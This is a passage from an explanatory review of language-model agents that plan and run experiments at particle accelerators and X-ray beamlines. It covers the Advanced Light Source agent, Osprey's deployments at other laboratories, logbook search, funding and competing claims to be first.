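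Other requests contradict known physics. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user asks for an absorption scan of manganese at 25 kiloelectronvolts (keV). The absorption edge for manganese's innermost electrons, called the K-edge, is at about 6.539 keV. At this energy, X-rays become able to knock out those electrons, so absorption rises sharply. The agent notices the mismatch, proposes a scan around the correct energy and waits for the user to confirm it.

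Language models can get numbers like this wrong, so the agent has tools for looking them up. These include xraydb, a Python library of X-ray data, and the Henke database, which holds atomic scattering factors. Chan and colleagues overstate the benefit when they write that this "guarantees" accurate values in the plan, because the model still has to call the tool, look up the right element and edge, and use the result in the right step.

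The manganese example is also an easy test. The beamline's X-rays only go up to 12 keV, so the control system should have refused 25 keV even if the agent had missed the error. A request for manganese at 7.1 keV would be a better test, because the beamline can reach that energy and no limit would stop the scan. That energy is also very close to the K-edge of iron, so the user may have typed the wrong element rather than the wrong energy. The agent couldn't know which, and a user who meant iron but quickly approved the "corrected" manganese scan would get good data on the wrong element.

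Chan and colleagues describe how the agent handles each kind of request but don't report how often it succeeds. The team could measure this without a beam by giving the agent a few hundred requests, some with deliberate errors, and counting how many errors it catches and how many error-free requests it flags.

### Choosing an angle for a thin film

The first measurement used grazing-incidence small-angle X-ray scattering (GISAXS), a method for studying structures in thin films. The X-rays strike the film at a shallow angle, often less than a degree, so they travel a long way through it. Structures in the film scatter some of the X-rays, and the pattern on the detector depends on the structures' size and spacing. Small-angle scattering covers sizes of about 0.5 to 100 nanometres, according to *SAXS / WAXS / GISAXS*, a guide from CAMD, a synchrotron centre at Louisiana State University.

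If the angle between the beam and the film is too shallow, the X-rays reflect from the surface and barely enter the film. If it is too steep, more of them pass into the material underneath, and the signal from the film weakens relative to the background. Scientists usually estimate a good angle, try it and adjust.

A user asked the agent for a GISAXS measurement of a polymer film on silicon, with 3.5 keV X-rays. The agent planned to align the sample automatically and then scan the angle. It suggested a starting value of 0.37 degrees and a scan from 0.25 to 0.55 degrees, with a detector image at each of 31 angles spaced 0.01 degrees apart.

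These values make physical sense. Every material has a critical angle, below which it reflects X-rays almost completely. Chan and colleagues don't name the polymer in the film, but at 3.5 keV the critical angle is roughly 0.35 degrees for a common polymer such as polystyrene and 0.5 degrees for silicon. Between the two angles, X-rays enter the film but reflect from the silicon below, so they cross the film twice. The agent's starting value was just inside this range, and its scan covered all of it.

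The signal was strongest relative to the noise at about 0.45 degrees, eight steps away from the angle the agent suggested. The difference is not surprising, since a film can be denser or rougher than expected, and a small alignment error would shift every angle in the scan.

The user appears to have chosen the best angle. Chan and colleagues write that the user watches the detector images change during the scan and identifies the best conditions from the contrast of the features. They describe Finch as essential here for "monitoring, interpretation, and user validation". They also mention the signal-to-noise ratio, but not how anyone calculated it, and they list no capability for picking the best image from a scan. The agent's main contribution was to scan a range wide enough to include the best angle. If it had measured only at 0.37 degrees, or scanned only 0.05 degrees to either side, the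 user would have missed that angle.

The user then asked for the centre of the beam and a horizontal line cut. The agent fetched the images from Tiled, the server that stores the beamline's data, and ran the two analysis capabilities to produce a graph of scattered intensity.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the agent reduces manual tuning compared with the usual method. That is plausible, but they didn't time a GISAXS measurement done by hand. The automatic alignment probably saved much of the effort, and users could get the same benefit from a button in Finch that starts the alignment routine.

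### Five absorption edges from one request

X-ray absorption near-edge spectroscopy (XANES) measures how strongly a sample absorbs X-rays at energies close to an element's absorption edge. The position and shape of the edge depend on the element's chemical state, so a scientist can learn, for example, whether the manganese in a battery electrode has lost electrons during charging. A sample with several elements needs a separate scan for each one.

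A user asked the agent to scan manganese, cobalt, nickel, copper and zinc, with 61 readings for each element, spaced 1 electronvolt (eV) apart from 30 eV below its K-edge to 30 eV above. The agent looked up the five K-edges and prepared a scan around each. The beamline then took 305 readings of fluorescence, the X-rays that the sample gives off after absorbing some of the beam.

The spectra showed all five edges at the expected energies. This is better evidence of correct work than the flat curves from the insertion-device measurement, which would have looked the same if the script had read the wrong signal. Each scan here covered only 60 eV, and the edges of these elements are hundreds of eV apart, so the graph would have shown no edge if the agent had looked up the wrong element or mixed up two scans.

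For comparison, an experienced user prepared and ran the same experiment by typing Bluesky commands. Finding the edge energies, choosing the scan settings and preparing the plans took about four minutes, compared with about one minute with the agent. The measurement took the same time in both cases because the plans were equivalent and used the same settings.

One comparison shows that the agent can be faster than an experienced person at this task, but it gives little idea of how much time the agent usually saves, because another user, or the same user on another day, might be quicker or slower. The times are also approximate, and if both are rounded to the nearest minute, the person could have taken anywhere from about two to nine times as long as the agent. It is also unclear whether the agent's minute includes the time the user spent checking the plan.

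The share of total time the agent saves depends on how long the scans take, which Chan and colleagues don't report. At one second per reading, 305 readings take about five minutes, and the agent shortens the job from nine minutes to six. At five seconds per reading, the scans take about 25 minutes, and the agent shortens the job by only about a tenth.

The agent may also save time only once per visit. A group with 60 similar samples could prepare the five scans for the first sample and reuse them for the other 59. The agent would then save three minutes in total, not three hours.

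The fourfold gain is much smaller than the hundredfold gain for the accelerator measurement, probably because there was much less work to save. The scan procedure already existed, and an expert only had to look up five numbers and type them in. An expert with a small script to look up the numbers might have been as fast as the agent.

Chan and colleagues want to help new and occasional users, who need the agent more than experienced users do and may not know Bluesky at all. Such a user could easily spend an hour on the same task or need help from the beamline staff, so the agent may save them much more time. A useful test would compare how long several newcomers take, and how many mistakes they make, with and without the agent.

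### One request on two simulated beamlines

The third case tests whether the same request can work at beamlines with different equipment. A scientist may know the size of the structures in a sample but not which energy and detector distance would reveal them at a particular beamline. Chan and colleagues gave the agent a request for features of 250 to 500 ångströms (25 to 50 nanometres) at two beamlines.

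Both beamlines were simulations. Beamline A had the operating parameters of 5.3.1, with an adjustable energy of 5 to 12 keV and a detector up to about 1.5 metres from the sample. Beamline B resembled another ALS beamline, 7.3.3, with a fixed energy of 10 keV and a detector fixed at about 3 metres.

The agent first has to convert the size of the features into momentum transfer, written q. This quantity describes how much scattering changes an X-ray's direction, in a form that allows comparison between different X-ray energies. For a feature of size d, the relation is

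q = 2π/d

so 500 ångströms corresponds to a q of about 0.013 per ångström, and 250 ångströms to about 0.025. Larger features have a smaller q and scatter X-rays closer to the direct beam.

For beamline A, the agent chose 6 keV and the full 1.5 metres. Beamline B's settings were fixed, so the agent checked that they could reach the requested range and then started alignment and measurement.

A short calculation supports both answers. At small angles, X-rays of wavelength λ scatter from a feature of size d at about λ/d radians. On a detector at distance L, they land about Lλ/d from the centre of the beam. For the larger features at beamline A, this gives 1,500 millimetres × 2.07 ÷ 500, or 6.2 millimetres.

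| | Beamline A | Beamline B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 6 keV | 10 keV |
| Wavelength | 2.07 ångströms | 1.24 ångströms |
| Detector distance | 1.5 metres | 3 metres |
| Signal from 500-ångström features | 6.2 mm from the centre | 7.4 mm from the centre |
| Signal from 250-ångström features | 12.4 mm from the centre | 14.9 mm from the centre |

The patterns would be similar in size because the longer wavelength at beamline A mostly offsets the shorter distance. At 5 keV they would match exactly, because the wavelength would be twice as long and the distance half as long. Chan and colleagues don't explain why the agent preferred 6 keV, but one reason to stay above the minimum may be that air and samples absorb lower-energy X-rays more strongly.

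The real Beamline 7.3.3 could make this measurement. Its detector pixels are 0.172 millimetres wide, according to the Advanced Light Source, so the signal would fall about 43 to 87 pixels from the centre. The Advanced Light Source's *Beamline 7.3.3* gives the smallest measurable q as 0.004 per ångström, which is about 2.4 millimetres from the centre on a detector at 3 metres, so the signal would also be well clear of the direct beam.

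The request was not very demanding, because Beamline A could probably have measured the same features at many other settings. Even at 12 keV, the signal would land 3.1 to 6.2 millimetres from the centre, which may be far enough out to measure. A request for 2,000-ångström features would have been harder, because their q of about 0.003 is below the limit of Beamline 7.3.3, so the agent should have refused.

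Chan and colleagues describe one request that only beamline A could satisfy, an energy scan near the K-edge of copper, at about 9 keV. The agent prepared the scan for beamline A. For beamline B, it explained that that beamline's fixed energy didn't match the edge, and asked for clarification or suggested other measurements.

These examples suggest that the agent can adapt a request to a written description of a beamline, but they are weak evidence that it would work at a second real beamline. One caption says "the resulting measurements" cover the same range, but no X-rays struck a sample in this test, and nobody compared data from two instruments. A simulation also leaves out many of the practical problems of moving software between beamlines, such as a motor that counts in the opposite direction or a recorded detector distance that is a few centimetres wrong.

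The agent would need more work before it could run at the real Beamline 7.3.3. The Advanced Light Source lists the beamline's data-acquisition software as LabVIEW on Windows, whereas both simulated beamlines used Bluesky. Programmers would have to connect Bluesky to the equipment or write backends that control it through LabVIEW. The language model might need few changes, because it would be given the same capabilities, but Chan and colleagues don't estimate how long the other work would take.

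Time for such a test is limited because Beamline 7.3.3 will close permanently when the long upgrade shutdown begins. The ALS is designing a replacement elsewhere on the ring, which might be easier to equip for the agent because its developers could plan for Bluesky and Finch from the start.

### Models, tokens and cost

The agent's software ran on a Linux workstation with eight processor cores and 62 GiB of memory. The workstation accessed the language models remotely through CBorg, so the beamline needed no AI hardware of its own. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for planning and OpenAI's GPT-4o for its other language tasks.

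A typical cycle of alignment, XANES and data retrieval used about 75,000 input tokens and 3,600 output tokens. Input is much larger because the models read instructions, capability descriptions and earlier results at each step, while the plans and tool calls they write are short. For a visit with 60 samples, Chan and colleagues project 4.5 to 5.9 million input tokens and 0.21 to 0.27 million output tokens. The low end of each range is about 60 times the figure for one cycle. The total depends on how the agent manages its sessions, probably because the models have more to reread in a long conversation.

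This is cheap at list prices. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), effective 31 August, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* lists $2.50 and $10. The table shows what the cost would be if one model had handled all the tokens. The real cost would be between the two, depending on how the tokens were split between the models.

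| | All at Claude Sonnet 4.6 prices | All at GPT-4o prices |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle | $0.28 | $0.22 |
| 60 samples, lower projection | $16.65 | $13.35 |
| 60 samples, upper projection | $21.75 | $17.45 |

A visit with 60 samples would therefore cost roughly $13 to $22. Both companies charge less for input that a model has recently processed, so the bill could be lower. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 costs a third less per token than Sonnet 4.6, although it might use a different number of tokens for the same work.

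Berkeley Lab's staff may pay nothing directly, since CBorg is free for them according to EHS Data Standards, a software project that also uses the gateway. Another facility would have to pay for its own access, but even $22 is small compared with the cost of running a beamline for several days. Writing and maintaining the backends would almost certainly cost much more than the tokens.

### A separate agent for stored data

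Researchers at the ALS have also built agents that search old measurements instead of preparing new ones. *Agentic AI for Large Dataset Exploration and Knowledge Discovery at Synchrotron Facilities* (Hexemer, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which Alexander Hexemer presented on 22 September at the European XFEL in Germany. Several of the researchers also worked on the Beamline 5.3.1 agent, but this system uses LangGraph directly, and the description does not mention Osprey.

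A beamline can produce data faster than people can look through them. With the new system, a scientist types a question, and specialized agents retrieve relevant measurements from Tiled, run analysis routines and combine the findings. Other agents build a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, from published papers, experimental records and earlier analyses. The graph might link a feature in a scattering pattern to how the film was prepared and to a paper on the same material.

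The team tried this on small-angle and grazing-incidence scattering data from the ALS. Hexemer and colleagues report that the agents identified trends in structure, flagged unusual scans and found data sets worth a closer look. They don't report how often the agents were right.

Searching stored data can't move any hardware, so the main risk is a wrong conclusion. A scientist can quickly check whether a scan flagged by an agent is unusual, but would have to search the archive by hand to find unusual scans the agent missed. The team could estimate how many the agents miss by asking experts to label a sample of old scans and comparing the agents' choices with those labels.

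## Installing the system at other accelerators

The Beamline 5.3.1 team has moved its agent between beamlines only in simulation, but Osprey's developers have installed their framework at accelerators outside Berkeley. By May 2026 they counted deployments at seven US Department of Energy (DOE) facilities. They describe three of these deployments, but not in enough detail to show how often operators use the system.

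Accelerators are custom machines, so laboratories rarely share the software that runs them. In the current version of Osprey, every facility uses the same platform and keeps its own settings in a profile, a small set of files separate from the shared code. Hellert, Martino and colleagues explain that a facility upgrades by pointing its profile at a newer version of the platform. If each laboratory edited its own copy of the code, its staff would have to merge those edits into every new release. That would have been a lot of work in 2026, when the developers replaced the whole planner.

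### What a new facility has to supply

A laboratory can start without connecting to its accelerator, because Osprey includes simulated hardware. After that, its staff must provide a list of channels, a connection to the control system, limits on what the agent may change, and the local rules that experienced operators know. The tutorial covers these in roughly that order.

The channel list probably needs the most work. Osprey's *Part 4*, written for the version before the redesign, recommends giving the channel finder a description of the machine, its naming conventions and rules for ambiguous requests. A facility with a good middle layer can export much of this, but one with cryptic names and few descriptions has to write the descriptions itself. Otherwise, the agent may choose channels that exist but are the wrong ones, which the automatic checks can't catch. The facility can start with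 its main signals. Describing 1,000 of them at a minute each would take about 17 hours.

The connector comes next. It translates general operations, such as reading a value or querying the archive, into the commands of the local control system. Hellert, Martino and colleagues list connectors for EPICS, LabVIEW and DOOCS, while the documentation for Osprey version 0.10.6 lists EPICS, LabVIEW and Tango, another control system for large facilities. A laboratory that uses a different control system has to write its own connector. Fermilab's ACNET is on neither list, but Osprey has read live ACNET values there, so someone presumably wrote a connection for it.

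Even with a working connector, the agent may misinterpret values if the channel descriptions omit the units. Laboratories use different units, so a change of 0.5 could be small at one and very large at another.

The facility also has to enter its whitelist and the limits for each channel. A channel missing from the whitelist is usually just an inconvenience, but an outdated limit is more dangerous. If engineers install a power supply that tolerates less current than the old one and nobody lowers the maximum, the software will allow a setting that could damage it.

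Permissions can differ between groups of users. The ALS builds several containers from its profile, each with its own access rights, and the control room downloads the one it needs. In May 2026, the developers still listed individual user accounts as a planned feature. Until a facility has them, it may need another way to record who approved a change.

The tutorial covers local procedures last, with examples from an imaginary facility: waiting two seconds between magnet steps, reading the main current monitor rather than the backup, and checking interlocks before opening or closing vacuum valves. In the redesigned version, a profile can store instructions like these as "skills", which are written guidance for a particular kind of task.

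These rules guide the language model but don't restrict it. If the model omits the two-second wait, no automatic check will add it. The lack of a check may be acceptable for a rule about which of two current monitors to prefer, but not for a rule about a valve that could let air into the ring. A facility should enforce rules like the one for the valve in hardware or tested code, and use the written instructions only as a reminder.

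A facility can also write its own tools. The ALS replaced Osprey's general Python capability with separate ones for analysing data, making plots and operating the machine, because only the last needs safety checks and approval. The older tutorial recommends starting with the language model Claude Haiku for every task and switching to a stronger model only where the results are poor. According to the tutorial, Haiku costs about a tenth as much as the larger Claude Sonnet.

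Thorsten Hellert told Berkeley Lab, "You can plug Osprey into a new facility and it works." That may be true of the shared platform, but a facility without good channel descriptions or a reliable table of limits has months of its own work to do before the agent is useful or safe. Hellert, Martino and colleagues call bringing a new facility online "a routine operation", but they don't report how long any of the seven installations took.

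### What the seven deployments amount to

Hellert, Martino and colleagues name only three of the seven facilities: the ALS, SLAC's X-ray laser and Fermilab's main accelerator complex. The other four are probably at the other laboratories in the Multi-Office Accelerator Team (MOAT), the DOE project that is installing Osprey. At the January workshop, MOAT's leader, Jean-Luc Vay, told Reichel that the goal was to deploy Osprey at Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Jefferson Lab, Oak Ridge and SLAC. That is also seven, but it doesn't prove that each laboratory has one of the facilities, because some of the laboratories have more than one accelerator.

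There is little public evidence of what Osprey does at the other four. Osprey's *Logbook Search Service (ARIEL)* lists ready-made software for importing logbooks from Jefferson Lab and Oak Ridge. This suggests that developers have prepared for those sites, but it doesn't show that operators there use the agent.

"Deployed" can mean anything from a program that starts on a control-room computer to one that operators rely on every shift. In April 2026, Fermilab described MOAT's systems as "still in the early stages of development" and reported an "initial deployment" of Osprey. A month later the count of installations was seven, so most were probably new and on trial. The number of weekly requests at each site and the share that operators found useful would show which installations had become routine.

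Fermilab also reports that Osprey speeds up "specific tasks" by a factor of 100, without naming them. The figure matches the one for preparing the insertion-device measurement at the ALS, so it probably isn't a separate result from another accelerator.

Berkeley Lab has said that fusion facilities and observatories are adopting Osprey too. In the abstract for their May conference paper, Hellert and colleagues say "the same architecture" is being applied at ITER, a fusion experiment in France, and at the Extremely Large Telescope in Chile. Both are still under construction, so neither can be using an agent in routine operation. All eight people who wrote the abstract work at US laboratories, and the full paper doesn't mention either project. Applying the same architecture might mean borrowing the design rather than installing the software. "Adopting" therefore seems too strong until someone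 at ITER or the telescope describes an installation.

### Tuning the X-ray laser at SLAC

The Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS) at SLAC in California is a free-electron laser. It sends electrons down a straight accelerator and through long rows of magnets to produce very short, intense pulses of X-rays. The intensity depends on how well the magnets steer and focus the electrons, so operators often have to retune the machine.

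Operators already had a program called Badger, which they use to run optimization algorithms from Xopt. An optimizer changes a few settings, measures the pulses, and uses the result to choose what to try next. Before it can start, an operator has to choose the algorithm, the settings it may vary, the range for each, and the quantity to improve. Hellert, Martino and colleagues say this setup can take up to 15 minutes.

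At LCLS, a plain-language request to tune the machine replaced that work. Osprey used records of earlier runs to make all four choices, then set up the routine and started it. The pulse intensity improved "substantially" during live operation.

The paper gives no figure for the improvement or the number of runs. Even a large gain would be hard to credit to the agent, because Xopt did the tuning and might have done just as well if an operator had configured it. The gain also depends on the starting point, since a badly tuned machine has more room to improve. SLAC could compare the agent fairly with experienced operators by alternating between their configurations, starting from similar conditions each time.

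At 15 minutes saved per run, a crew that tuned the machine four times a day would save at most an hour a day. But the developers describe the setup work as a long-standing barrier to routine use of these optimizers. If operators have been tuning by hand to avoid that work, an agent that makes the optimizer easy to start could also improve the beam, a benefit not counted in the time saved.

Staying within ranges that worked in past runs is unlikely to lose the beam, but the best settings may lie outside them, especially after a repair or a change of X-ray energy. The agent could also repeat an old habit simply because the records contain many examples of it.

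In the insertion-device scan, an operator could read the script and work out each gap setting before approving it. An optimizer chooses each setting only after measuring the effect of the last one, so the operator can approve the ranges but not the individual values. This makes accurate channel limits even more important. The paper doesn't describe what the LCLS operators saw before they let the routine start.

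### An outdated explanation at Fermilab

At Fermilab, staff used Osprey while troubleshooting the main accelerator complex. It retrieved a past explanation and compared logbook entries with the database that describes the machine's parameters and with live readings from ACNET. Within minutes, it found that the old explanation didn't fit the machine's present configuration. Fermilab's accelerator experts then confirmed the mismatch and Osprey's description of the machine's current state.

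This is a common trap in troubleshooting. Suppose a logbook entry from 2019 blames a particular power supply for a drop in beam, and engineers have since moved that magnet to a different supply. Someone in a hurry could find the entry, recognize the symptoms and spend an hour testing the wrong equipment. (The example is hypothetical, since Hellert, Martino and colleagues don't describe the fault.)

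The experts' confirmation makes this better evidence than a plot that only looks right. But it is one case, selected by the developers, and they don't report whether staff later found the true cause or how long the same comparison would have taken by hand. They also don't report how often the agent accepts an outdated explanation, the mistake that would waste the most operator time.

That error rate matters because Fermilab expects MOAT's AI to learn from documented repairs and provide "an immediate solution", with citations to the original records. A citation lets an operator check that someone wrote the explanation, but the machine may have changed since then. The comparison with live readings made the answer useful in this case.

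Researchers could test the agent's diagnoses on old faults with known causes instead of waiting for new ones. They could give it only the records that existed on the day of each fault and count how often it finds the cause. Some of the faults should resemble earlier ones but have different causes.

### Searching logbooks with Ariel

Osprey's logbook search is called Ariel, short for Agentic Retrieval Interface for Electronic Logbooks. Hellert, Iliev and colleagues explain in *ARIEL* why operators need more than a search box. The logbook of Jefferson Lab's CEBAF accelerator gained more than 1.25 million entries in fourteen years, but only about 15% were operational notes written by people. The rest are mostly automatic records, such as alarms and shift sign-ins. The notes are short and full of local abbreviations, so an operator searching for one may have to guess the exact words a colleague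 used years ago.

Each facility runs its own Ariel database. An adapter program first converts local entries to a common format with standard fields for time, author and any attachments. Other programs can then add a summary, keywords, the full forms of abbreviations, and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings, so a search for "cavity trip" might find an entry that mentions only an "RF fault".

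An operator can search by keyword or by meaning, or let the agent combine several searches. If asked to summarize a month of injector faults, the agent could look up the names of the injector's parts, search for each one and write a report. Hellert, Iliev and colleagues also describe a search for past times when the machine was in a similar state.

A few commands set up a trial version by creating a project from a template, starting the database, and loading a demonstration logbook. If the software that calculates embeddings is missing, Ariel uses keyword search instead. Staff should check which kind of search they have, because keyword search can miss entries that are worded differently, and an operator who finds nothing may wrongly conclude that the fault is new.

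#### How well the search works

The accuracy figures come from Jefferson Lab. One test there compared how well six embedding models could find the body of a logbook entry from its title. The best model put the right entry among its first ten results about 52% of the time, and the worst about 15%. A model that Hellert and others had trained on accelerator-physics papers ranked near the bottom, probably because hurried logbook notes are very different from journal articles.

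Another test used 276 abbreviations and similar terms. When the software added the full form, such as "Beam Position Monitor" for "BPM", to both the entries and the query, the share of relevant results in the first ten rose by 29%. Adding it only to the query made the results 17 to 22% worse on three measures. An embedding represents the whole text at once, so the extra words shifted the query away from entries that contained only the abbreviation. A facility could therefore make its search worse if it added full forms to queries but not to its old entries.

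The practical value of the 29% relative gain depends on the starting level, which the paper doesn't give. The share of relevant results could have risen from 20% to 26%, or from 60% to 77%.

By May 2026 Ariel had two prototypes, one using the demonstration logbook and one connected to the ALS's real logbook, which has about 120,000 entries. The paper reports no accuracy figures for the ALS logbook. Neither prototype was at Fermilab, so it is unclear whether the search in the Fermilab case used Ariel.

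A facility with sensitive logbooks would need a local language model as well as a local database, because an outside provider would receive any entries the agent retrieved. Hellert, Iliev and colleagues say that raw logbook data never leave the site, but that is true only of the database.

### MOAT and its funding

According to *Overview of the US DOE Multi-Office particle Accelerator Team (MOAT) project* (Vay, Edelen and colleagues, 2026), MOAT is part of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI that the US government launched on 24 November 2025. The project began in 2025 as a "seed effort" of seven national laboratories, according to its website. It belonged to the Transformational AI Models Consortium, a group that builds AI models from the DOE's data and expertise.

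The seed project's budget is hard to establish. On 10 December 2025, the Department of Energy announced more than $320 million in funding (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*), but that total covers AI work across the whole department.

In March 2026, the Department of Energy invited teams to apply for a second round of funding (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). On 8 October, it named 12 winners of its larger, "Phase II" awards, which total $159 million (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One of them is MOAT-Core, the expanded project, which Berkeley Lab leads.

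The DOE's entry for MOAT-Core doesn't list the award amount. The average award for the 12 projects is $13.25 million, and the trade publication MeriTalk reported that Phase II awards would range from $6 million to $15 million over three years. If MOAT-Core's award is in that range and its 16 institutions split it equally, each would receive between $125,000 and about $310,000 a year. That might pay for one specialist at each site, which is another reason to maintain one shared platform.

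Berkeley Lab says the award expands the collaboration from the original seven laboratories to 16 institutions. This is the number of partners, not of accelerators that run Osprey. The next deployments will be at other DOE accelerators, and Hellert expects the platform eventually to reach dozens of facilities worldwide.

MOAT-Core will also connect Osprey to digital twins, which are simulations continually updated with readings from a real machine. Operators could try a change on the twin before making it on the accelerator. A good twin could also expose faults in an agent's code that Osprey's present simulator misses. Fermilab plans to try out MOAT's tools at FAST/IOTA, its test facility for accelerator technology.

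The third aim is to help design new accelerators. Designers have to choose the type, strength and position of many magnets, and only a few combinations work well. An agent could set up and compare simulations much faster than a person, with no risk of losing a real beam.

The DOE describes the goal as a platform to "autonomously run and design particle accelerators", which would go well beyond the published ALS measurement.

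### The new ring at the ALS

Berkeley Lab also plans to use Osprey to help run and optimize ALS-U, the upgraded Advanced Light Source. The new storage ring will be closely packed with powerful, compact magnets (Stewart 2026, *ALS-U Integrated Plan for Dark Time*). A second new ring, the accumulator, will supply it with electrons. Staff had installed the accumulator's magnets by autumn 2025 and will start testing the accumulator while the present storage ring is still running.

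The table shows the schedule that the Advanced Light Source published in its update of 23 September 2026.

| Period | Plan |
|---|---|
| July to December 2026 | No beam while crews replace the main electrical switch station |
| Late January to June 2027 | Several months of beam, interrupted by accumulator tests |
| Spring 2027 | A month without visiting scientists, then about six weeks with the ALS shut for roughly four days a week |
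| July to December 2027 | At least three months of beam, depending on when the long closure starts |
| October 2027 at the earliest | Start of "dark time", when crews replace the storage ring |

The length of the dark time is less certain. The same update gives both 22 months and "at least two years". Stewart's talk in May put it at 21 to 22 months, and the Advanced Light Source used 22 months in its call for 2027 proposals. The longer estimate seems safer for planning because, according to the update, removing and installing the ring will take longer than originally expected.

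If the closure starts in October 2027 and lasts two years, it will end in October 2029. The first beam will probably be weak and unstable, and the ALS expects to need a year or more after the closure to return to steady operation, so visiting scientists may not have full service again until late 2030.

The ALS team has less than a year of beam left on the present ring to test the redesigned Osprey. The team could repeat the insertion-device measurement with the new agent and compare the result with the published one, but accelerator physicists will also need time for the accumulator.

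The Accelerator Assistant could be most useful during the new ring's startup, but that could also be when its work is most difficult. Staff will have many unusual measurements to make, which is the kind of work the agent is for. But the archive will contain no normal readings from the new magnets, so the agent couldn't base safe limits on the last three days of readings, and an optimizer would have no earlier runs to learn from. The old logbook's 120,000 entries could also mislead the agent, since many will describe removed equipment.

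The ALS can prepare for some of this during the closure. If the engineers give the new channels clear names, units and descriptions as they install them, the agent won't need a middle layer to interpret old codes. They could also mark logbook entries about the old ring, so that a search in 2029 doesn't return a 2019 repair as the fix for a fault in the new ring.

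## Agents at other accelerators and beamlines, and the claim to be first

Berkeley Lab presents the Accelerator Assistant as the first system of its kind. Other laboratories had connected language models to accelerators and X-ray instruments before the insertion-device measurement became public in September 2025, so whether the claim is true depends on its exact wording.

In the abstract of their journal paper, Hellert and colleagues say theirs is the first agentic system driven by language models "to autonomously execute multi-stage physics experiments on a production synchrotron light source". They word the claim differently in each of the introduction and the conclusion, and Berkeley Lab's news report, *Agentic AI Enables Advanced Light Source Experiments*, has a fourth version.

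| Where the claim appears | What was first | What an earlier rival would need to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction of the paper | A system of several language-model agents in a production synchrotron | Worked at such a facility, even on simple tasks |
| News report | A language-model system able to conduct multi-stage physics experiments autonomously "at" a production synchrotron | Run such an experiment anywhere at the facility, including a beamline |
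| Abstract | A language-model system that does this "on" a production synchrotron light source | The same, if "light source" includes the beamlines |
| Conclusion | A language-model system that ran one multi-stage experiment on the storage ring | Run such an experiment on the ring itself |

The versions differ so much because "synchrotron" can mean either the accelerator or the whole facility around it. A beamline experiment takes place at the facility but normally doesn't involve operating the accelerator ring. The wording in the conclusion is the most careful. It also omits "autonomously" and mentions a single experiment, which fits the evidence better because the team has published only one in detail.

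### What the qualifiers exclude

The claim would be hard to defend without the words "language-model", because other kinds of software were already choosing X-ray measurements on their own. FAST, a program at Argonne National Laboratory, analyzes microscope data as they arrive and chooses which spots to measure next. In a test at Argonne's synchrotron, the Advanced Photon Source (APS), it found every tiny bubble trapped under a thin layer of tungsten diselenide. Chan and colleagues, who built the Beamline 5.3.1 agent, cite experiments from 2023 onwards in which machine learning steered data collection.

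News reports often call both optimizers and language models "AI". For example, *Cornell team shares national award for AI-guided X-ray experiments* (2026) describes a test in Ithaca, New York, in which a remote AI system analysed readings from a metal sample and directed the next measurements. That description would fit either kind of system.

The claim to be first is limited to "multi-stage physics experiments," which excludes assistants that mainly answer questions. CALMS, at Argonne National Laboratory, combines language models with facility documents and instrument controls. Argonne reports that CALMS gave relevant, truthful answers to all 14 test questions about planning experiments. Such advice can be very useful to a visiting scientist, but the test did not cover running an experiment.

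A "production" machine serves users routinely, so the word excludes accelerators that exist for research and development. "Synchrotron" excludes every other kind of apparatus. For example, *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that brought an uncalibrated nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer to a frequency precision of about 1 hertz. That work came a year after the ALS measurement, but it wouldn't have been a rival even if it had come first, because it didn't use a synchrotron.

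"Autonomously" excludes much less than it seems to, because at the ALS it covers only the work between an operator's approvals.

### Three earlier systems

The ALS team acknowledges that its work draws on GAIA, an assistant for accelerator operators at the German laboratory DESY. Mayet (2024) connected an open-weight language model to the accelerator's control system, electronic logbook and design documents. Using the ReAct method, the model could look up information, write control scripts and, if needed, act on the machine directly.

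Most of the ingredients of the Accelerator Assistant were therefore public in May 2024, 16 months before the ALS preprint. Hellert and colleagues thank Mayet for insights from a "pioneering" prototype that guided their early work. They distinguish their system from GAIA by setting and scope. GAIA was a prototype at a research linear accelerator, and Mayet presents it as a help to operators rather than a system for running whole experiments. GAIA doesn't meet the "production synchrotron" qualifier under any reading.

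Also in May 2024, Kaiser and colleagues posted *Large Language Models for Human-Machine Collaborative Particle Accelerator Tuning through Natural Language*, which later appeared in *Science Advances*. An operator described the goal in ordinary language, and the language model tuned the beam optics, the arrangement of magnets that focuses and steers the beam. Kaiser and colleagues compared the model with established optimization methods.

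The model in that study did the optimizing itself. At SLAC's X-ray laser, Osprey only configured an existing optimizer and started it. The second approach looks safer for a real machine, because engineers can test an optimizer thoroughly before an agent uses it. Brookhaven researchers who use agents at a beamline also leave the numerical work to established software. They note that optimizers made only of language models can compete on some simulated problems without noise, but a working accelerator always has noise.

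Chan and colleagues count the Kaiser study among those in which agents operated real instruments, while the Accelerator Assistant's developers call it a proof of principle. Either way, the study covers one task, tuning, without searching an archive or chaining separate programs, so it doesn't meet the "multi-stage" qualifier.

VISION, an assistant from Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, came next, in December 2024. It has separate language-model components for different jobs, and its developers ran it on a beamline workstation. A scientist could speak an instruction, and the system would turn it into commands for the instrument. *VISION* (2024) reports the first voice-controlled experiment at an X-ray scattering beamline.

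VISION conflicts with the broadest version of the ALS claim, because it was working at Brookhaven's synchrotron, also a production facility, nine months before the ALS preprint. The two systems could still differ if only the ALS one counts as "multi-agent", but that depends on how independent a component has to be to count as an agent. VISION doesn't contradict the narrower versions of the claim, because it turned one spoken instruction into one operation, a much smaller task than the ALS system's six-stage measurement on the ring.

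### The closest rivals

The most serious competition for the claim to be first comes from Argonne. Vriza and colleagues posted *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* in early September 2025, before the ALS preprint of 21 September. They used a group of agents at the Hard X-ray Nanoprobe, an APS beamline with a very finely focused beam.

One agent looked at images of the sample and picked out suitable nanoparticles. Another wrote code to operate the instrument, a third reviewed the code, and an executor ran it. In a simpler test without images, the code writer chose the correct function and settings for a scan. Of the models tested on the image task, only OpenAI's o3 consistently located the particles with high precision. With a weaker model, the system might have scanned empty parts of the sample.

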